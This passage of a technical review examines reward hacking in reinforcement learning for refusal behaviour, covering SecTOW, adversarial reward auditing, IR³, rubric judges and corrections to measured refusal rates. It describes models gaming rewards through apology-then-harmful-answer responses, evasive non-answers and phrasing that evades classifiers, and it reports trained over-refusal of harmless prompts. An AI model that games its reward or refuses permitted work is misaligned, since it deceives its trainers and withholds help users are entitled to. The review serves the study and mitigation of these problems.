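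The "competing" part of the method is a separate reward for the model's thinking. On harmful prompts, harmful thinking earns a reward of up to 0.3, whether or not the answer is safe. Kim and Kumar expect this to help the model work out whether a suspicious prompt is dangerous. Thinking tokens and answer tokens get separate advantages. When the researchers instead added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response, the thinking grew increasingly harmful and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

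A policy could earn the thinking reward by writing toxic text that has nothing to do with the prompt. Kim and Kumar checked for this by having another model rate how relevant the thinking was. On harmful prompts, the policy's thinking scored 0.87 out of 1, the same as the starting model's, so the policy doesn't seem to have done this.

They checked less thoroughly for evasive answers. They measured compliance as the share of responses that weren't refusals on three sets of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, so a vague reply counted as a success. They also tested mathematics, science and reading, where their model did better than versions trained with simpler rewards. These results make it unlikely that the model became vaguer in general, but the reward would favour evasion most on suspicious-looking prompts, which those tests don't cover.

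Their headline score also penalizes blanket refusal only lightly. It is the quadratic mean of safety and compliance (the square root of the average of their squares). Their model scores 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answer. A model that was perfectly safe but refused every harmless prompt would score 0.71. The same model would score 0 on the F1 score that Mu and colleagues calculate from safety and non-refusal.

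### Matching refusal phrases to labels

*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward of the three designs. It trains a "defender" that answers questions about images and an "attacker" that writes prompts to get past it. Each of the defender's training prompts is labelled with whether the defender should refuse. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list of common refusal phrases. The reward is 1 if the defender's behaviour matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

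R and B are both 1, so the threshold is one half. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything earns an average of 0.5, the same as answering everything. Refusing only the harmful prompts earns 1, so blanket refusal is not the best policy under this reward.

Even so, needless refusals became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues planned for this by measuring the defender's refusals on harmless validation prompts and stopping training when they reached 5 per cent. With this rule, the final defender refused 0.8 per cent of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and its accuracy was 54.2 per cent. Without the rule, it refused 13.3 per cent and its accuracy was 52.9 per cent. The extra training did not make the defender safer. Attacks succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on one benchmark with or without the rule, and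 on another they succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time with it and 3.2 per cent without it.

Dai and colleagues call over-refusal reward hacking, but their reward gives 0 for refusing a harmless prompt. A better explanation may be that the defender learned to tell harmful from harmless training prompts by features that don't carry over to exam questions. In that case, a larger penalty for needless refusals might not help much, but adding more varied harmless prompts might.

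The defender can game the reward in two ways. On a harmful prompt, it can write a refusal phrase and then give the harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, it can write anything that doesn't contain a refusal phrase. The attacker's training would not fix the first problem. That training uses a guard model that reads the defender's response, so the attacker could find prompts that produce an apology followed by harmful content. But the defender would still earn full reward for that response when it trained on those prompts.

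Dai and colleagues monitored over-refusal but don't report looking for either trick. Their early-stopping rule would miss both, since neither raises the refusal rate on harmless prompts. The final defender answered 54.2 per cent of MMMU questions correctly, compared with 54.1 per cent before training, which is some evidence against the second trick.

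## Ways to reduce gaming and to check the trained model

Early stopping, as Dai and colleagues used it, limits needless refusals but doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Other methods are meant to keep models from being rewarded for gaming, by correcting the classifier, lowering suspicious rewards or asking more questions about each response. Researchers have tested only some of these methods on refusals.

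### Updating the classifier during training

The robot arm that Singh and colleagues trained failed at every task when the classifier was fixed, so they kept correcting the classifier while the arm practised. At regular intervals, the program selected the image with the highest success probability since the last check, a person judged whether it showed success, and the program retrained the classifier with that answer.

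Singh and colleagues found that having people label the cases where the classifier was least certain, as many labelling schemes do, worked poorly for training a robot arm. The arm was exploiting false positives, which are found among the images that the classifier rates as successes. Each run needed 25 to 75 human labels, which covered less than half a per cent of the arm's steps.

They combined this with a second method, based on earlier work by Fu and colleagues, that needs no human labels during training. It keeps retraining the classifier to distinguish the original examples of success from what the arm is currently doing. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

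| Classifier | Pushing a mug | Draping a cloth | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected with human labels | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained on the arm's own images | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The human checks would be easy to adapt to refusals. If training rewards refusing, people should check the responses with the highest refusal probabilities, which might include fragments like the four-word reply about Marlon Brando. If it penalises refusing, they should check those with the lowest, which might include boilerplate like the reply about Karl Marx.

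The automatic method would be harder to adapt. It labels every image from the arm as a failure, even when the arm has succeeded, and relies on the original examples to balance this out. With this method, a refusal classifier would be trained on more and more real refusals with the wrong label as the policy improved.

Because a corrected classifier still has mistakes for the policy to find, developers have to keep checking until the end of the run.

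### Training one model to find flaws and another to detect them

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for a reward model's flaws before the main training begins. The researchers train a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit.

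The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity as input instead of the response's text. Its training examples of good responses are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response to the same prompt, apparently for reasons other than those that made people prefer that response. The researchers retrain the Auditor as the Hacker produces new exploits, and keep some older ones in the training data so that the Auditor can still detect them.

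They then train the actual policy with the reward

R_gated = R × A^γ

R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severe the discount is. With γ = 2, a response that scores 0.9 keeps a reward of 0.73 if A is 0.9, but only 0.04 if A is 0.2.

The researchers tested the method on sycophancy, needlessly long responses and programs that cheat on their tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

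| Measure | Before RL | No remedy | KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model is the closest equivalent here to updating a classifier. The researchers retrained it once, on the Hacker's responses, and then trained a policy with it in the usual way. This simpler method achieved 64 to 85 per cent of the Auditor's improvement, depending on the measure.

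Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to the Auditor's continuous checking, and argue that a policy can eventually get around a reward model that developers repair only once. But they freeze the Auditor before the policy's training begins, so a policy trained for longer might get around it too. The Auditor's access to the reward model's internal activity may matter more than its continuous checking. When GPT-4 judged the same kind of responses from their text alone, it separated exploits from genuine responses less clearly.

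The experiments didn't include refusals, and an Auditor trained on other kinds of gaming might not help much. Detection transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length but poorly to and from code. A developer would also need access to the classifier's internal activity, which rules out phrase lists and most hosted judges. If rewards can be negative, the developer would have to rescale them before applying the formula. For example, if a refusal scores −5, multiplying that by a number close to zero raises the reward.

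### Reconstructing the reward and penalising exploited features

In *IR³*, the same group (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method on over-refusal. The method starts with a model that has already learned to game its reward and infers what the reward favoured by reversing the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If training made a response much more common, the response probably scored well.

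A network learns to score one response from the trained model higher than each of four responses from the original model. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits each score into contributions from a small number of features, such as the presence of an apology. The researchers flag any feature that raises the score on a few hundred known examples of gaming and contributes at least two standard deviations more on them than usual. They then train the model again with a reward that ignores the flagged features or subtracts their contributions.

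In the over-refusal case, the method flagged 19 features. Seven corresponded to stock refusals, seven to hedging and deference, and five to phrases about safety.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Original reward with a KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Flagged features ignored | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features subtracted | 8.2% | 91.2% |

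Subtracting the features removed about two thirds of the needless refusals without reducing the appropriate ones. This is encouraging, but the figures count only refusals, so they would not show whether the model had learned to replace some of them with evasive replies. The original reward was also a general model of human preferences, not a refusal classifier.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only after training, when the developer has already spent money on a flawed model. It also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming, so it is less useful against tricks nobody has noticed. A developer who trained with a refusal classifier would already have the reward, however, and could search the classifier directly for exploited features.

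### Asking several questions instead of one

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks separately, and the reward depends on how many the response meets. OpenAI's rule-based rewards and Balbastre and colleagues' most successful unlearning reward both use this approach with refusals.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how rubric-based rewards can fail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check its responses against the rubric criteria. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same responses, but their judgments did not affect the training.

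Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise, so gaming was greatly reduced but not eliminated.

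About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things, and the response supplied only one. A refusal rubric could have the same problem. If one criterion is "apologises briefly and declines the request", a judge may accept a response that apologises and then writes the forged sick note the user asked for. Splitting the criterion in two would make this mistake less likely.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

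Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had too few criteria for faults. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 9 per cent depended on whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. Their evidence is correlational. The rubric from Balbastre and colleagues is less one-sided. Three of its five questions are about faults, and the reward drops to zero if the response reveals information about the person. This may partly explain why it worked well.

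Two other methods change the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Dropout needs several criteria to choose from, so it can't protect a reward that consists of a single refusal score.

### Which remedies researchers have tried on refusals

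| Remedy | Evidence on refusals |
|---|---|
| Human labels for the highest-scoring outputs | None; tested on robots |
| Retraining the reward model on a Hacker's responses | None; tested on sycophancy, length and code |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | None; tested on the same three problems |
| IR³ | Reduced needless refusals from 23.4% to 8.2% |
| KL penalty | Reduced needless refusals from 23.4% to 18.2% in the IR³ comparison |
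| Rubrics | Worked well in OpenAI's safety training and, after a warm start, in unlearning |
| Switching off parts of a guard model | Corrected the guard's errors, but nobody trained a policy against the repaired guard |

The remedies with no evidence on refusals could still work, but a developer who uses any of these methods has to check the result.

### Auditing the trained policy

An audit should use prompts and judges that were not used in training. Balbastre and colleagues set aside a fifth of each person's prompts before training and didn't use them even to decide when to stop. However, their audit and reward judges both came from OpenAI, so they might share some mistakes. Using judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

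Checking the model during training, not only at the end, can show when gaming began. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check every 20 training steps, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. A growing gap between their scores suggests gaming. The researchers also check that the training reward is still rising, because a remedy that only slows learning can look as if it prevents gaming.

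The audit should count refusals, evasive non-answers and useful help separately. In this invented example, a developer has penalised refusals on harmless prompts:

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30% | 2% |
| Evasive non-answer | 3% | 35% |
| Useful help | 67% | 63% |

The refusal rate has fallen almost to zero, but the model helps slightly less often than before. An audit that combined refusal with avoidance would show a small increase, from 33 to 37 per cent, and wouldn't reveal that avoidance had replaced refusal. Harmful prompts need a separate table, because refusing them is usually right.

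Users often get sampled replies, so an audit should sample several for each prompt and not just take the most likely one, as Balbastre and colleagues did. An audit that checks only the most likely reply might miss that a model refuses a prompt one time in five.

### Checking the judge against people

An independent judge still makes mistakes, so people need to label some of the trained policy's responses too. For example, in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 50 responses without seeing each other's labels. Under their written guidelines, a response was a refusal if it declined the main request, even implicitly, and a non-refusal if it attempted the request with warnings or reported that the request was impossible.

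A majority vote of three automatic detectors caught all 20 refusals but also flagged 5 of the 30 other responses as refusals. With only 20 refusals in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent. The researchers left out empty and garbled responses. An audit of a policy trained against a classifier should include them, because the policy may have learned to produce them.

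*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a more serious problem when it checked its refusal detector, which combined a phrase search with a small language model. The detector often flagged responses that gave an answer surrounded by hedging. Three people reviewed 500 of the flagged responses, and the researchers used their labels to test an automatic screen for such mistakes. The screen marked 36.5 per cent of all 218,901 flagged responses as probably not refusals. Checking a sample of flagged responses can reveal this kind of error, but it cannot reveal refusals that the detector missed.

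### Correcting a measured refusal rate

If people have measured a classifier's error rates, a formula can correct the refusal rate it reports. Specificity is the share of non-refusals that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. The classifier flags some real refusals and some other responses, so

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

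true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction's denominator is Youden's J, which also appears in the theory of random errors.

The phrase list that Quan and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. It flagged 57 of 200 responses, or 28.5 per cent, although people had labelled 47 per cent as refusals. The formula recovers the human figure:

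(0.285 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.564 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.247 / 0.526 = 0.47

The match is exact, apart from rounding, because the error rates came from the same 200 responses. New responses would add uncertainty. If the list flagged 28.5 per cent of 1,000 new responses, the method from Lee and colleagues would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 58 per cent for the true refusal rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the recall, which is based on only 94 refusals. Labelling more refusals would narrow the interval more than running the list on more responses would.

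### Why the correction fails after training against the classifier

Lee and colleagues report that the corrected rate stays unbiased when the new responses differ from the labelled sample. This can hold only if the classifier's recall and specificity stay the same, as they might if refusals only became rarer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states the same assumption for anyone who reuses a judge's error rates on another model. Training a model against the classifier is likely to violate this assumption.

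Suppose a developer uses the phrase list to penalise refusals, and the policy learns to refuse in words that the list doesn't contain. The policy still refuses 30 per cent of the time, but the list's recall has fallen from 0.564 to 0.05. Its specificity hasn't changed. The list now flags

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.038 × 0.70 = 0.0416

or about 4.2 per cent of responses. With the old recall, the formula gives

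(0.0416 + 0.962 − 1) / 0.526 = 0.007

The developer would conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of responses are refusals, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

Measuring the recall again would fix the formula in principle, but not in practice. The denominator would be only 0.012, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the measured rate would change the estimated refusal rate by about 8 percentage points. If recall fell to 0.038, the list would flag refusals and answers equally often, so the denominator would be zero and the measured rate would not depend on how often the policy refuses.

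A very low measured rate is therefore poor evidence of success. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of customer transaction agents, argues that without human labels, a rate of 0 per cent from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. Some studies also set the corrected rate to zero when the measured rate is below the known false positive rate, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when comparing reviewers' comments. After training against a classifier, such a zero could just mean that the classifier's recall had collapsed.

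If the developer rewards refusals instead, the formula can give a refusal rate above 100 per cent. With its original error rates, the phrase list could flag at most 56.4 per cent of any large set of responses, even if all of them were refusals. If it flagged 95 per cent after training, the corrected refusal rate would be 173 per cent. The policy might be using the listed phrases more often when it refuses, which would raise recall, or putting them into its answers, which would lower specificity. Someone would have to read the responses to tell which.

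### Labelling a new sample

Developers can have people label a sample of the final policy's responses instead of relying on old error rates. The sample should include both responses the classifier flagged and ones it didn't.

Responses that the classifier flags as refusals need checking, because a smaller share of them are real refusals when training makes refusals rare. In the training dataset labelled for *CompOrca* (2026), only 1.28 per cent of responses failed to comply. WildGuard found 96.8 per cent of these, but four fifths of the responses it flagged had complied.

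People can estimate how many refusals the classifier missed by labelling a random sample of the responses it did not flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 2,000 responses from a trained policy, a measured refusal rate of 5 per cent. People label all 100 and find 80 refusals. They also label 200 of the other 1,900, chosen at random, and find 20 refusals, which implies about 190 among the 1,900. The estimated total is 270 refusals, or 13.5 per cent of responses, and the classifier found only about 30 per cent of those refusals. Because people labelled only 200 unflagged responses, the true refusal rate could plausibly be between 10 and 17 per cent, and labelling more would narrow that range.
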